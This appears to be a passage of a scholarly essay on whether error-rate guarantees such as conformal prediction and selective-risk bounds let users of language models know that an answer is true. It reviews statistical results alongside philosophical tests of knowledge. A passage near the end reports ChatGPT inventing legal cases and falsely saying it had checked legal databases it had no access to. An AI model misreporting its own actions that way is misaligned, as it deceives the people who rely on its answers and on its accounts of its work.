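For $P(\text{correct})$, they use the system's accuracy on the calibration set, which is only an estimate. If 60 of 100 calibration answers are correct, the system's true accuracy could easily be 52 or 68 percent. Their result is therefore weaker than a binomial limit, which allows for this sampling error, though the problem shrinks as the calibration set grows.

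They tested small language models on six data sets, with thresholds that allowed the system to answer between 10 and 90 percent of the questions. They measured confidence by how strongly the parts of the network that store factual knowledge changed its internal state. Of the methods they compared, theirs had the highest average accuracy, at 75.0 percent of the answers given. Even with this better selection, a quarter of the answers were wrong, far more than the 5 percent in the bridge case.

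### A threshold that fails by luck

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, found a gap in another recent method, which several of them had helped to develop. That method chose the most permissive threshold at which the calibration errors, plus an allowance of one extra error, stayed within the target share of the answers. They constructed an artificial example with 25 calibration cases in which the exact selective risk was 20.8 percent, above the target of 20 percent.

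The excess is small, but it refutes the claim that the method always meets its target. The proof for split conformal prediction relies on the fact that raising a conformal threshold only adds answers to the set, so the chance that the set contains the right one can't fall. That proof doesn't apply here because, when developers loosen a confidence threshold, each additional correct answer lowers the selective risk and each additional wrong one raises it. The measured rate can then rise above the target and fall below it again, so the most permissive threshold that passes may have passed by luck.

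To fix this, Wang and colleagues first use separate data to certify a stricter starting threshold with a safety margin. The final calibration can then loosen the threshold, but they limit the number of steps so that even an unlucky set of added answers can't use up the margin. With 95 percent confidence in the certification, the target holds on average over possible final calibration sets, but not for every threshold that might result.

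The table gives some of their results for a target of 20 percent. "Original" is the method with the gap, and "repaired" is the better of their two new versions. CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce an answer from memory.

| Data set | Model | Original: answered | Original: wrong | Repaired: answered | Repaired: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
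| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 19.4% | 67.2% | 8.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5-32B | almost 100% | 16.0% | 77.5% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 10.4% | 92.8% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5-32B | 99.9% | 4.7% | 99.9% | 4.7% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |

The repair barely reduces the number of questions answered on ARC-Challenge, where both models are well within the target error rate even if they answer almost everything. On TriviaQA, the smaller model could answer only four questions in a thousand with the repaired method, compared with a third of them with the original, which kept the measured error rate just under 20 percent. The certified error rates are mostly far below the target, so the repaired method withholds many answers that the models could safely have given.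 Both models are small, and a stronger one would have to withhold fewer answers.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with Learn then Test, an older approach that tests each threshold statistically and guarantees the error rate with high probability for the threshold it selects. Learn then Test answered more questions in 51 of 60 comparisons. This counts in its favour, especially since its guarantee applies to the threshold developers actually use.

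On CommonsenseQA, loosening the starting threshold for Qwen2.5-32B added about ten answers per hundred questions. Around 23 percent of those answers were wrong, which is above the target error rate. The total error rate stayed below 8 percent because few of the answers that had passed the stricter threshold were wrong.

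## From the population to the single answer

The extra answers from Qwen2.5-32B were wrong much more often than its answers overall, so a user who received one of them and relied on the overall error rate would underestimate the chance that it was wrong. Any guarantee that averages over many cases can hide a difference like this.

### Common and rare questions

Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions. It answers 950 common ones with 99 percent accuracy and 50 rare ones with 20 percent accuracy. The expected number of correct answers is

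$$950 \times 0.99 + 50 \times 0.20 = 940.5 + 10 = 950.5.$$

The developers can truthfully say that the system answers about 95 percent of questions correctly, but someone who asks a rare question will get a wrong answer four times out of five.

The 95 percent figure is marginal coverage. *Conditional coverage* is a success rate that holds for each kind of case separately and, in its strictest form, for every individual case. If $X$ is the question, $Y$ the correct answer and $C(X)$ the set of answers that the system outputs, the two requirements are

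$$\text{marginal: } P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \text{conditional: } P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \text{ for almost every } x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tells a patient to expect her blood pressure to fall by 10 to 15 points. If the doctor's method has 95 percent marginal coverage, such statements could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. A young patient would not be reassured that other people's accurate predictions made up for the error in hers.

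The error rate within a group that makes up a share $g$ of all questions can be as high as $\alpha/g$, by the same calculation as for selective risk. A 5 percent bound therefore allows an error rate of up to 50 percent in a group that makes up a tenth of the questions, and it sets no limit for a group that makes up a twentieth or less. The system above could get all 50 rare questions wrong and still meet the bound if it made no mistakes on the common ones.

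The average also changes with the mix of questions. If 30 percent of users' questions were rare, the same system would be right only about 75 percent of the time, even though it was no worse at either rare or common questions. The original guarantee would no longer apply, because the new questions would not be exchangeable with the calibration questions.

### Why no method can promise this for every case

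A user would naturally prefer a conditional guarantee. But Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about the distribution of the data, such a guarantee is useless in practice. Barber and colleagues restate the result for numerical predictions, where $C(x)$ is a range of values. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible distribution, then under every distribution

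$$E[\text{length of } C(x)] = \infty$$

for almost every $x$, apart from particular values of $x$ that have a positive probability of occurring. An infinitely wide range always contains the truth, but it tells the patient nothing.

The bridge case helps show why. Suppose there are 100 possible years, and none of the calibration questions is about this bridge or anything very like it. Imagine a second distribution that differs from the real one only in a tiny group of questions, including this one. Within that group, the correct answer is equally likely to be any of the 100 years. If the group is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same under both distributions, so the system will output the same list.

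Under the second distribution, a list of $m$ years contains the right one with probability $m/100$, so the system would have to list 95 years on average to be right 95 percent of the time. Since it can't tell from its data which distribution is the real one, it has to list about 95 years in either case. When the answer can be any number, the possible answers could be spread over any distance, so the range has to be infinite. A system that either gives one answer or withholds it would have to withhold it at least 95 percent of the time, because its answer might be wrong for every question in the tiny group.

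This argument depends on requiring the method to work for *every* distribution. Developers who assume that similar questions have similar error rates can dismiss the second distribution. Barber and colleagues note that, under suitable assumptions of this kind, some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the target as the amount of data grows. The result therefore leaves open whether someone can have good reason to trust a particular answer, but it shows that an error count can't provide that reason without a further belief about which questions are alike. That belief is open to the same sort of doubt that Steele and Colyvan raise about statistical models in court.

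Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement of 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. Developers can meet it by tightening the overall error rate from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\delta$. They would need 99.5 percent marginal coverage to protect every group of at least 10 percent, and 99.75 percent to protect groups as small as the rare questions. That would make the ranges much wider. Their main theorem shows that, without assumptions, no method can do essentially better. The requirement is demanding because it covers every large enough group, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

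### Guarantees for chosen groups

Developers can do much better if they choose the groups in advance. They can then calibrate each group separately, provided the groups don't overlap. With 50 rare calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold for rare questions is the 49th score, because $51 \times 0.95$ rounds up to 49. People who ask rare questions will then get longer lists, but at least 95 percent of those lists will contain the right answer.

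Gibbs, Cherian and Candès found a method that also works for overlapping groups. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is equivalent to the equation

$$E\big[w(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

for every bounded weighting $w$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\}$ is 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. Instead of requiring the equation for every weighting, they require it only for a chosen collection. For example, if $w$ is 1 for rare questions and 0 for all others, the equation requires coverage of exactly $1-\alpha$ on rare questions. To achieve this, the method lets the threshold vary with features of the question.

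The same equation protects against some changes in what users ask. If rare questions become six times as common but no harder, the new population is a reweighted version of the old one. The guarantee still holds if the developers included that weighting.

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied this approach to text from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model. In one experiment, the model wrote short biographies of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. The researchers grouped these people by how many views their pages received in a month, from over a million to fewer than a hundred. Only 1.5 percent of the people were in the least-viewed group.

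Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which uses one threshold for everybody, was less reliable for biographies of obscure people than for those of famous ones. The new method came close to the target in every group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. But the target was lenient, because a biography with up to three false claims counted as a success. A stricter target would have left little text, because the available confidence scores were poor at separating true claims from false ones.

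They also tested medical questions, with a 90 percent guarantee that an answer would contain no false claims. The older way of scoring claims kept 24 percent of them on average, and a learned combination of four scores kept 39 percent. The older filter deleted nearly all of an answer about how often a shingles vaccine was required. They therefore let the guarantee vary so that most answers kept at least 70 percent of their claims. The shingles answer then remained almost complete, with a stated probability of 63 percent that everything in it was true.

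These stated probabilities ranged from about 50 to 85 percent and closely matched how often the answers were free of false claims. But GPT-3.5-Turbo itself judged the claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which language models had written, so "true" here means roughly "supported by the reference answer". An accurate figure of 63 percent is still more useful to a patient than an empty reply, and it shows her that she shouldn't repeat the advice as fact.

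Developers can't calibrate for groups they haven't thought of, but they can look for signs of uneven performance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers measures of how far a method falls short of conditional coverage, and software to compute them.

### The calibration set actually drawn

Like marginal coverage, the conformal guarantees for chosen groups average over possible calibration sets. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* points out, an unusual set could lead to errors in nearly all future cases. Users have to rely on one particular set, so they would like to know how high the error rate could be with that set.

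Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, gives new proofs of a bound that answers this. If the cases are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least

$$1 - e^{-2n\gamma^2}$$

over the choice of $n$ calibration cases, the resulting threshold has coverage of at least $1-\alpha-\gamma$. With 999 cases and a 95 percent target, developers can be 95 percent confident that coverage is at least 91.1 percent. A sharper bound in the same paper raises this to 92.9 percent. Neither bound requires assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

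For a group $G$, the bound is looser. When one threshold rule covers $d$ groups, the main term in Duchi's bound on a group's extra errors is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\, d \log n}{n\,P(G)}}.$$

Here $n\,P(G)$ is the expected number of calibration cases in the group. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, this term is ten times as large as for the whole population. Duchi shows that no method can improve much on this rate in general.

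If the developers calibrate separately on the 50 rare questions, coverage averages about 96 percent over possible calibration sets, but one set in twenty would give less than about 91 percent. With 999 questions from the whole population, one set in twenty would give less than about 93.8 percent.

### The reference class of a single answer

The user's question about the bridge belongs to many groups, including questions about bridges, questions about the 1930s, and perhaps questions about little-known towns. The system may have a different error rate in each group. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of which group to use the *reference-class problem*. A reference class is the group of cases from which someone takes a frequency to apply to a single case.

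Guaranteeing the same rate in every chosen group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about bridges and 1,000 about the 1930s, and 40 questions belong to both groups. If the system gets those 40 wrong and all the others right, it answers 96 percent of the questions in each group correctly but gets every question about 1930s bridges wrong.

Narrower groups contain fewer calibration cases, which makes Duchi's bound looser. The narrowest group contains only this question, so its error rate is 0 percent if the answer is right and 100 percent if it is wrong. If the user stops at a broader group, she may find several equally narrow groups with different error rates. The guarantee gives her no reason to treat any one of these rates as the rate for her answer.

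The questions for which the system outputs a single answer are especially relevant to assertion, because users are most likely to repeat those answers without a hedge. Errors can be concentrated in these answers, as they can in the answers of a system that sometimes abstains. If a system gives a single year for 600 of 1,000 questions, and all 50 of its errors are among those, 8.3 percent of the single answers are wrong, compared with 5 percent overall. A reader commenting on a blog post about conformal prediction warned that users may assume single answers are at least as reliable as the overall guarantee.

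Courts face the same problem with market shares. The Blue Bus Company might run 80 percent of the blue buses in town but only 30 percent of those on that road at one in the morning.

Anna doesn't have the reference-class problem, because each ticket has the same chance of winning whichever group she puts it in before the draw, such as the even-numbered tickets or those sold on a Tuesday. Ben does have it, because his newspaper may misprint the results of late games more often than those of early ones, and he probably doesn't know either rate. So the problem can't explain why Ben seems to know and Anna doesn't. It does put the AI user in a worse position than Anna in one respect, because Anna knows the probability that her own ticket lost, while the user knows only an average over many questions, some of which may be much easier than the one she asked.

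### Recht's criticism and two replies

In 2024, the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Recht questioned the value of marginal guarantees in a series of blog posts. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman summarises his criticisms in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* He argues that people making a decision want a guarantee for the case in front of them, which conformal prediction can't provide without further assumptions. Their decisions may also change the population, so that exchangeability fails. And if they can correct a bad decision later, it may hardly matter whether the original range was right. Recht also complains that researchers care too much about proving coverage and too little about whether the ranges are narrow enough to use.

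Hullman accepts these limitations but argues that the value of a prediction set depends on who uses it and what information they would have without it. In her example, a doctor uses a neural network to help diagnose a skin condition. A list of several conditions might remind a hurried doctor of one she had overlooked. A longer list would signal that the case was difficult, but it might also distract her with irrelevant conditions. In a comment on the post, researchers describe a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with sets of a fixed size and the same coverage guarantee.

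This is a good defence of conformal prediction as an aid to decisions. It doesn't show that the guaranteed rate applies to the doctor's particular patient, and Hullman doesn't claim that it does. In a later post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, she criticises a commentary in *Nature Medicine* for describing the method as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". She also criticises sceptics who write as if every conformal method had only a marginal guarantee, when some methods offer guarantees for chosen groups.

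In his post *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, John Cherian, one of the researchers behind those methods, replied to a different part of the criticism. He imagines an admissions officer who wants a range for an applicant's final grades. She might ask whether the range is reliable for this applicant, and whether it is reliable given the particular students in the calibration set. He answers only the second question and leaves the first for later.

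Conformal prediction makes a small correction to an obvious procedure. With 100 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, the obvious threshold is the 90th score, which gives average coverage of about 89.1 percent. The conformal threshold is the 91st score, which gives about 90.1 percent. This difference is smaller than the effect of luck in drawing the calibration set, which moves the actual coverage by about three percentage points in either direction. Cherian concludes that the method's main value comes from choosing a good score and testing it on separate data.

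This concedes quite a lot to Recht, since the exact guarantee matters less than its prominence suggests. But Cherian is right that averaging over calibration sets is no reason to dismiss the method, because with enough calibration cases most sets give coverage close to the target. Averaging over applicants is a more serious problem, because a single threshold may still work badly for some kinds of applicants, however many past students the university adds to the calibration set.

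### The price of pooling errors

In *Marginally Useful*, Peter Cotton (2026) calculates how much worse this second kind of averaging makes a forecast. He considers developers who collect a model's past errors on numerical predictions and assume that every new prediction has the same distribution of errors. He compares the resulting pooled forecast with an ideal one that uses each case's true error distribution.

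He measures the difference with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that a forecast gave to the actual outcome. If $R$ is the error and $X$ is the information about the case, the pooled forecast falls short of the ideal one by an average of exactly

$$I(R;X).$$

This is the *mutual information* between $R$ and $X$, a measure of how much the details of a case reveal about the likely error. It is zero only if the errors have the same distribution in every case. Collecting more data or adjusting the pooled distribution doesn't reduce the loss. Even a model that always predicts the correct average will usually incur this loss if its errors vary more in some cases than in others.

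The same arithmetic works for answers that are either right or wrong. In the example with common and rare questions, the pooled forecast gives every answer a 95.05 percent chance of being right, while a better-informed forecast gives 99 percent for common questions and 20 percent for rare ones. The average loss from pooling is about 0.119, about four fifths of it from the rare questions. Cotton also interprets the loss as a gambler's profit. A gambler who could tell which questions were rare, and bet at odds based on the 95.05 percent figure, could increase her money by about 13 percent per question in the long run.

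Cotton doesn't dispute the coverage guarantee, and he thinks conformal prediction is often ideal when people need coverage, as in selective prediction. His result also doesn't apply to methods that adapt to the individual case. Developers could avoid the loss in this example by reporting separate rates for common and rare questions. But a gambler who could also tell which ten of the fifty rare questions the system would get right could still profit from the new odds.

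## Does an answer with only a guarantee behind it amount to knowledge

An average error rate can hide whether a system's answers depend on the facts at all. Suppose 2 percent of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. One diagnostic system answers "no" for every patient and uses no information about any of them. Another analyses a blood sample. It detects the disease in 98 percent of the patients who have it and clears 98 percent of those who don't. For 10,000 patients, the expected results are:

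| | Always "no" | Blood test |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 200 sick patients | 0 | 196 |
| Right about the 9,800 healthy patients | 9,800 | 9,604 |
| Right in total | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| "No" answers that are right | 9,800 of 10,000 | 9,604 of 9,608 |
| "Yes" answers that are right | None given | 196 of 392 |

Both systems are right 98 percent of the time, so the same 2 percent error bound holds for both. Yet a "yes" from the blood test is right only half the time. A patient who gets a "no" and knows only the bound can't tell which system it came from. If it came from the blood test, the answer would probably have been different had she been sick. If it came from the other system, she is in much the same position as Anna with her lottery ticket. So the bound alone doesn't determine whether she knows that she is healthy.

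This isn't a flaw in the proofs. The blog post *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?* notes that they hold for exchangeable cases whatever score the developers use, even one that ignores the patient.

Developers could distinguish the two systems with a different guarantee. If they bound the error rate at 2 percent among sick patients and also among healthy ones, the system that always answers "no" fails, because it is wrong about everyone who is sick. Any system that meets both bounds has a likelihood ratio for "no" of at least

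$$\frac{P(\text{no} \mid \text{healthy})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{sick})} \ge \frac{0.98}{0.02} = 49.$$

So some guarantees do contain information about whether answers track the truth. But this guarantee doesn't make every answer probable, since the blood test meets both bounds, yet half its "yes" answers are wrong. It would also be hard to obtain for a question like the year a bridge opened, because developers would need enough calibration questions for every possible year.

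### Three ways to arrive at 1932

Ben's grounds for believing that the Bulls won are the newspaper's report. The misprint rate is evidence about the newspaper, and it would be the same if the Bulls had lost. Most readers don't know the rate and seem to learn the score anyway. The 5 percent bound on the bridge system's errors is likewise evidence about the system, and it would be the same whatever year the bridge opened. If the user knows that the bridge opened in 1932, that knowledge must depend at least partly on how the system arrived at the answer.

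*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) argues that treating the output of conformal prediction as a probability distribution for the next case requires a further step, and that there is more than one way to take it.

Suppose a road scheme opened 95 of its 100 bridges in 1932 and the other five in 1933. A system that answers "1932" for every bridge is right 95 percent of the time and relies only on a base rate. Another system might recall each bridge's date from its training data and answer only when its confidence is high. A third might find each bridge's official opening record and copy the date.

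The table applies the sensitivity, safety and normic support tests, along with the likelihood ratio, to these answers. Philosophers developed the tests for cases such as lotteries and witness testimony, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories, not results they report about conformal or selective-risk bounds.

| Grounds for "1932" | Sensitive? | Safe? | Normic support? | Likelihood ratio |
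|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | No | No, if a 1933 opening is close | No | 1 |
| Recall with high confidence | If the training texts reflect the true date | If the system couldn't easily have been confident and wrong | Only if a confident error would need explaining | Above 1 if confidence varies with correctness |
| Retrieved record | Yes, usually | Yes, if errors in recording and copying are distant | Yes | High |

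The base-rate answer is just like an answer based on market share in the bus case. Normic support gives a less clear result for the disease case, however. Smith holds that a healthy person's sudden death would need an explanation. Perhaps an illness would too. If so, the fact that most patients are healthy could normically support a "no" from a system that examines nobody. Sensitivity and the likelihood ratio give the more plausible result here.

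Recall is harder to classify. Chiao points out that a language model completes "The first person to walk on the moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" because those words are the likeliest continuation. He concludes that the model's answer doesn't result from its standing in the right causal relation to the moon landing. But those words are common in the training data because Armstrong did walk on the moon first. If Buzz Aldrin had stepped out before him, books and newspapers would have reported that, and a model trained on them would probably have output Aldrin's name. The model's answer therefore seems to be sensitive to who walked first, by way of the texts. Its date for a bridge that the texts hardly mention may not be sensitive in this way, because the model may produce a year that is merely typical of such bridges.

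A confidence score can help to separate these cases. Suppose a system's preferred answer is right for 700 of 1,000 calibration questions and wrong for 300. Its confidence passes the threshold for 570 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. It therefore gives 600 answers, of which 5 percent are wrong. The likelihood ratio of passing the threshold is

$$\frac{570/700}{30/300} \approx 8.1,$$

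which raises the odds that an answer is right from 7 to 3 to 19 to 1. A different system might be right about 95 percent of all questions, with a confidence score unrelated to correctness. Its answers would have the same error rate, but passing the threshold would have a likelihood ratio of 1. The user can't tell from a 5 percent bound how much of an answer's probability comes from the threshold.

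Whether an answer with a 5 percent error bound has normic support depends on how its errors arise. The bound allows for some errors, but an expected error can still need a special explanation, as a guest's absence does in Smith's dinner example. An error in the road scheme would need no such explanation, since some bridges opened in 1933 and this could be one of them. If a system copies dates from official records and gets 5 percent wrong because some pages are damaged, each error has an explanation of the kind Smith requires. If it fills gaps in its training data with plausible years, a wrong year is a normal result of the process.

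The retrieved record gives an answer the best support, if the system really retrieved it. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, but it had no access to them. Many systems can now search for sources, but a citation still supports an answer only if the source exists and contains the claim.

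### Pritchard's untrustworthy parachute

Some recent work connects these debates directly. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) discusses cases such as a bank that can't observe whether an applicant will default and has to predict it from features such as employment status. *I-CALM* (2026) examines when language models should withhold answers and cites Williamson's knowledge norm. Its prompts describe rewards for right answers and abstentions and penalties for wrong answers. They also include general standards for responsible assertion.

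Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, applies the lottery example to AI. He accepts that generative AI is reliable, meaning its answers are very probably right, but argues that it is unsafe, meaning it could easily be wrong. On his account, trusting a source involves relying on it, which is appropriate only if the source is safe. He compares generative AI to a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He argues that nobody should trust this parachute, because it could easily fail.

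Pritchard thinks knowledge requires safety too, and that a ticket holder's belief that her ticket lost is safe if she reads the result in a respected newspaper but not if she considers only the odds. To argue that the odds aren't enough, he imagines an acquaintance who tears up your ticket because it is so unlikely to have won. You would be appalled and say that the acquaintance didn't know it was a losing ticket.

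Pritchard puts the AI user in the same position as the ticket holder because generative AI hallucinates, presenting false statements as fact. An expert who makes a mistake was at least trying to be accurate, he argues, whereas a generative system imitates what an expert would write, which usually produces accurate answers but can easily produce made-up ones. He calls this "epistemic indifference", a term from the scholar Johan Fredrikzon. He concludes that nobody can gain knowledge just by trusting generative AI, though people can gain it by combining an answer with independent support.

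The parachute example doesn't separate safety from probability very well. A 1 percent chance of death is a good reason to refuse to jump, however distant the possible worlds in which the parachute fails. Pritchard also mentions that skydivers carry a second parachute so that they could not easily be left without a working one. But someone who cared only about probability would want a second parachute too, since two independent 1 percent failures would coincide in only one of 10,000 jumps on average. The torn ticket is a better example, although part of the anger is surely about the acquaintance taking a risk with someone else's property.

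Indifference to the truth doesn't make a source unsafe either. Pritchard himself compares generative AI to a thermometer, which has no beliefs and no concern for accuracy, yet people learn the temperature from thermometers. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) denies that language models can make assertions but allows that they might still transmit knowledge, as reliable clocks do. So the argument has to rest on how easily a system produces false answers, which may vary greatly from one question to another.

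Pritchard doesn't discuss systems that abstain below a calibrated threshold. Such a system might easily have produced a false date for the bridge, but with low confidence, so it would have withheld the date and the user would have formed no belief. Safety concerns only the close worlds in which she forms her belief in the same way, so a false date that the system would have withheld doesn't make her belief unsafe. The threshold works like an editor who removes doubtful stories before the paper goes to print, and the guarantee measures how well the threshold does this.

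Pritchard could reply that the errors that pass the threshold are the ones the user has to worry about, and that one error in twenty answers is a lot. But a high rate can't be his whole reason, or Anna's belief would be the safest of all. He needs to show that a small change would be enough to make the system confidently wrong about this bridge. He has an example for images, where changes to pixels that a person can't see may cause a system to describe a picture completely wrongly. For text, developers could check whether rewording the question changes the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto's confidence score, which counts how many of five alternative answers contain a claim, is a rough test of the same thing. An answer that passes is stable, but it could still be wrong every time, perhaps because many websites repeat the same mistake.

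Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, is more optimistic about scientific uses of generative AI. He discusses AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GenCast, which forecasts the weather. Researchers train these systems with guidance from established theory and use confidence scores to screen out errors. Rathkopf argues that this turns hallucination into "bounded risk" and allows reliable inference. That is a good reason for scientists to use the systems, but Anna's risk of error is bounded too, and much more tightly. If AlphaFold's users know a protein's structure and Anna doesn't know that she lost, the difference is more likely due to the theory behind the predictions and the link between confidence and correctness than to the bound.

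### Vandenburgh and the space above the shoulders

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) compares some machine-learning outputs to the market share in the blue bus case. Its main example is a system that detects Covid from chest X-rays. The system's developers took X-rays of healthy patients from one collection and X-rays of Covid patients from another. The two collections tended to differ in the amount of space above patients' shoulders, and the system learned to use this difference. Vandenburgh argues that even if the system is usually right, a correct diagnosis may depend on how the patient happened to stand, and so fall short of knowledge.

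He gives two reasons for the comparison with buses. First, background statistics can make a system accurate almost automatically. If only 2 percent of patients have a disease, a system that rarely detects it will still be right about most patients. Second, developers usually train systems to be accurate, not to identify causes, so a system may do well by using the wrong features. He applies this only to some reliable systems, and notes that training for accuracy may sometimes lead a system to use the right features.

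The comparison is exact for a system that always answers "no". The X-ray system is a little different because it examines the patient's own image. In the original collections, the space above the shoulders has a likelihood ratio above 1, so it is closer to the tyre tracks in Wells's experiment than to the market share. In a hospital where everyone stands the same way, the ratio would fall to 1.

Vandenburgh doesn't discuss conformal prediction, but his example applies to it. If the developers calibrated the system on the same two collections and used it on new X-rays from them, exchangeability would hold and so would the guarantee, even though the system would still be relying on patients' shoulders. A valid error bound is therefore compatible with the fault that leads Vandenburgh to deny knowledge. At a new hospital, the guarantee would also no longer hold.

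He proposes to detect this fault by testing for safety. Researchers have created images that combine healthy lungs with the background features of Covid patients, and found that such a system does worse on them. This shows that it could have given the same diagnosis to a healthy patient. Vandenburgh doesn't think that any use of an irrelevant feature makes an answer unsafe, however. In a small example, a system has to determine whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant input $y$, which is 0 or 1 too. It computes

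$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and answers "1" if $z$ is greater than 0.5. If $x$ is 0, $z$ is always 0, and if $x$ is 1, $z$ is either 1 or 1.3. The calculation uses $y$, but no value of $y$ can make the answer wrong.

Whether a diagnosis is safe also depends on where people use the system. Suppose a detector mistakes SARS, another lung disease, for Covid. Vandenburgh thinks the detector's Covid diagnoses can be safe where SARS is very rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even a correct Covid diagnosis is unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS. He suggests that close worlds include any possibility whose probability is above a certain threshold.

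If a 5 percent chance of error is above the threshold, the AI user doesn't know the date, and by the same standard a court gains no knowledge from a witness who is wrong 30 percent of the time. If the threshold is higher than 5 percent, she may know the date, provided that nothing else makes error a close possibility. Vandenburgh needs that proviso for the lottery, because Anna's chance of winning would fall below any reasonable threshold. Although probability can explain why a likely error is a close possibility, something else must explain why Anna's unlikely error is one.

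### Newspapers make mistakes too

The argument that the AI user lacks knowledge because of the error rate also threatens ordinary knowledge from newspapers, witnesses and memory, which are sometimes wrong too.

The same argument applies to the complaint that AI systems rely on generalisations. Chiao compares an algorithm that predicts whether someone will return for trial with a judge who considers the person's age, demeanour, employment and criminal record. The judge also relies on how people with similar traits tend to behave, and the main difference may be that researchers have tested only the algorithm's generalisations.

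This is a strong objection to the view that a 5 percent bound rules out knowledge, but it doesn't show that the bound is enough for knowledge. The bound corresponds to the misprint rate, and Ben would know nothing about the Bulls if he had only that rate. He learns the score from a report that depends on what happened at the game. The user also has more than the bound, since she has the output "1932", but she can't tell whether that output depends on what happened at the bridge.

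A defender of the user can reply that Ben can't see this either. He wasn't in the newsroom, and a child can seemingly learn a score from the paper without having heard of editors. If Ben can know without checking, it would be unfair to demand more of the user. So if the system did retrieve the record, she may know the date even though she can't tell how the system got it. This reply doesn't help her if the system used a base rate, just as Ben would learn nothing from a newspaper that always reported a win for the home team, even if home teams nearly always won.

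Honest mistakes may also differ from inventions. Vandenburgh thinks that nobody should trust a person who makes up 10 percent of what he says, even if he knows the other 90 percent to be true. Pritchard would presumably put generative AI in this category. But if the person usually blushes when he makes something up, a listener who sees no blush has a better reason to believe him than his overall record provides. A confidence score that varies with correctness is useful in the same way, although such a signal would not help with inventions the speaker has come to believe.

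Another advantage of newspapers is that their methods change slowly. Magnus argues that quoting a single error rate for a chatbot makes no sense, because the rate depends on the topic, the wording of the prompt and the version of the software, which the developers may change between conversations. A guarantee partly addresses this by specifying the system and the population of questions it covers. The guaranteed rate may therefore no longer apply once the developers update the system, and users may not hear about the update.

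### DNA matches and prison sentences

Schmidt and colleagues argue that software that relies on statistics can provide more than bare statistical evidence. They count the DNA evidence against Martell Chubbs as individualised because the best explanation of the match is that he left the sample. They do not count the evidence about Eric Loomis as individualised. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him likely to reoffend.

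Loomis argued that the score described people like him rather than him in particular. Justice Bradley conceded that COMPAS compares an offender with a similar group and doesn't predict what the individual will do, but held that the judge had also relied on individual information. Schmidt and colleagues worry that a judge who sees an apparently objective score may give the individual information too little weight. They argue that the score itself lacks normic support, because nobody would need a special explanation if a person in a high-risk group didn't reoffend.

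They contrast the score with testimony from a convict's mother that he has been in a "downward spiral" for years, using harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped committing crimes, there would have to be an explanation, such as a religious conversion or a new relationship. This is plausible, but the mother's prediction also relies on what usually happens to people in such a spiral. COMPAS is a poor test of whether accurate statistics can be enough for knowledge, since its predictions are right only about 65 percent of the time.

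Only part of their case against COMPAS applies to the bridge. Their question about the best explanation does, although they don't ask it about conformal or selective-risk bounds. If the system copied "1932" from an official record, the best explanation of its output is that the bridge opened in 1932 and somebody recorded the date. If it outputs "1932" for every bridge in the road scheme, its answer can be explained without mentioning this bridge. They also argue that it is unjust to punish someone more severely because of a group he belongs to, especially if he can't leave it. That argument doesn't apply here, because a wrong date may mislead the user but doesn't treat the bridge unfairly.

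Their treatment of DNA does not settle the matter against the user. They deny that a match is individualised when there is still a 5 percent chance that someone else left the sample, but that figure is the chance that this particular match is accidental, whereas the system's bound is an average over many answers. A date from an official record might have a chance of error far below 5 percent, even if the system's bound is no lower.

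### How a guarantee can help

A thermometer's inspection certificate can give someone a reason to accept the reading, even though nobody can learn the temperature from the certificate. An error-rate guarantee could help the user in the same way. Suppose the system did copy the date from the official record, but she has read about hallucinations and suspects that it made up the year. Her suspicion may prevent her from believing the answer, or make it unreasonable to do so. If she then learns that at most 5 percent of the system's answers to such questions are wrong, she has less reason for suspicion and can more easily rely on the good grounds the answer already had.

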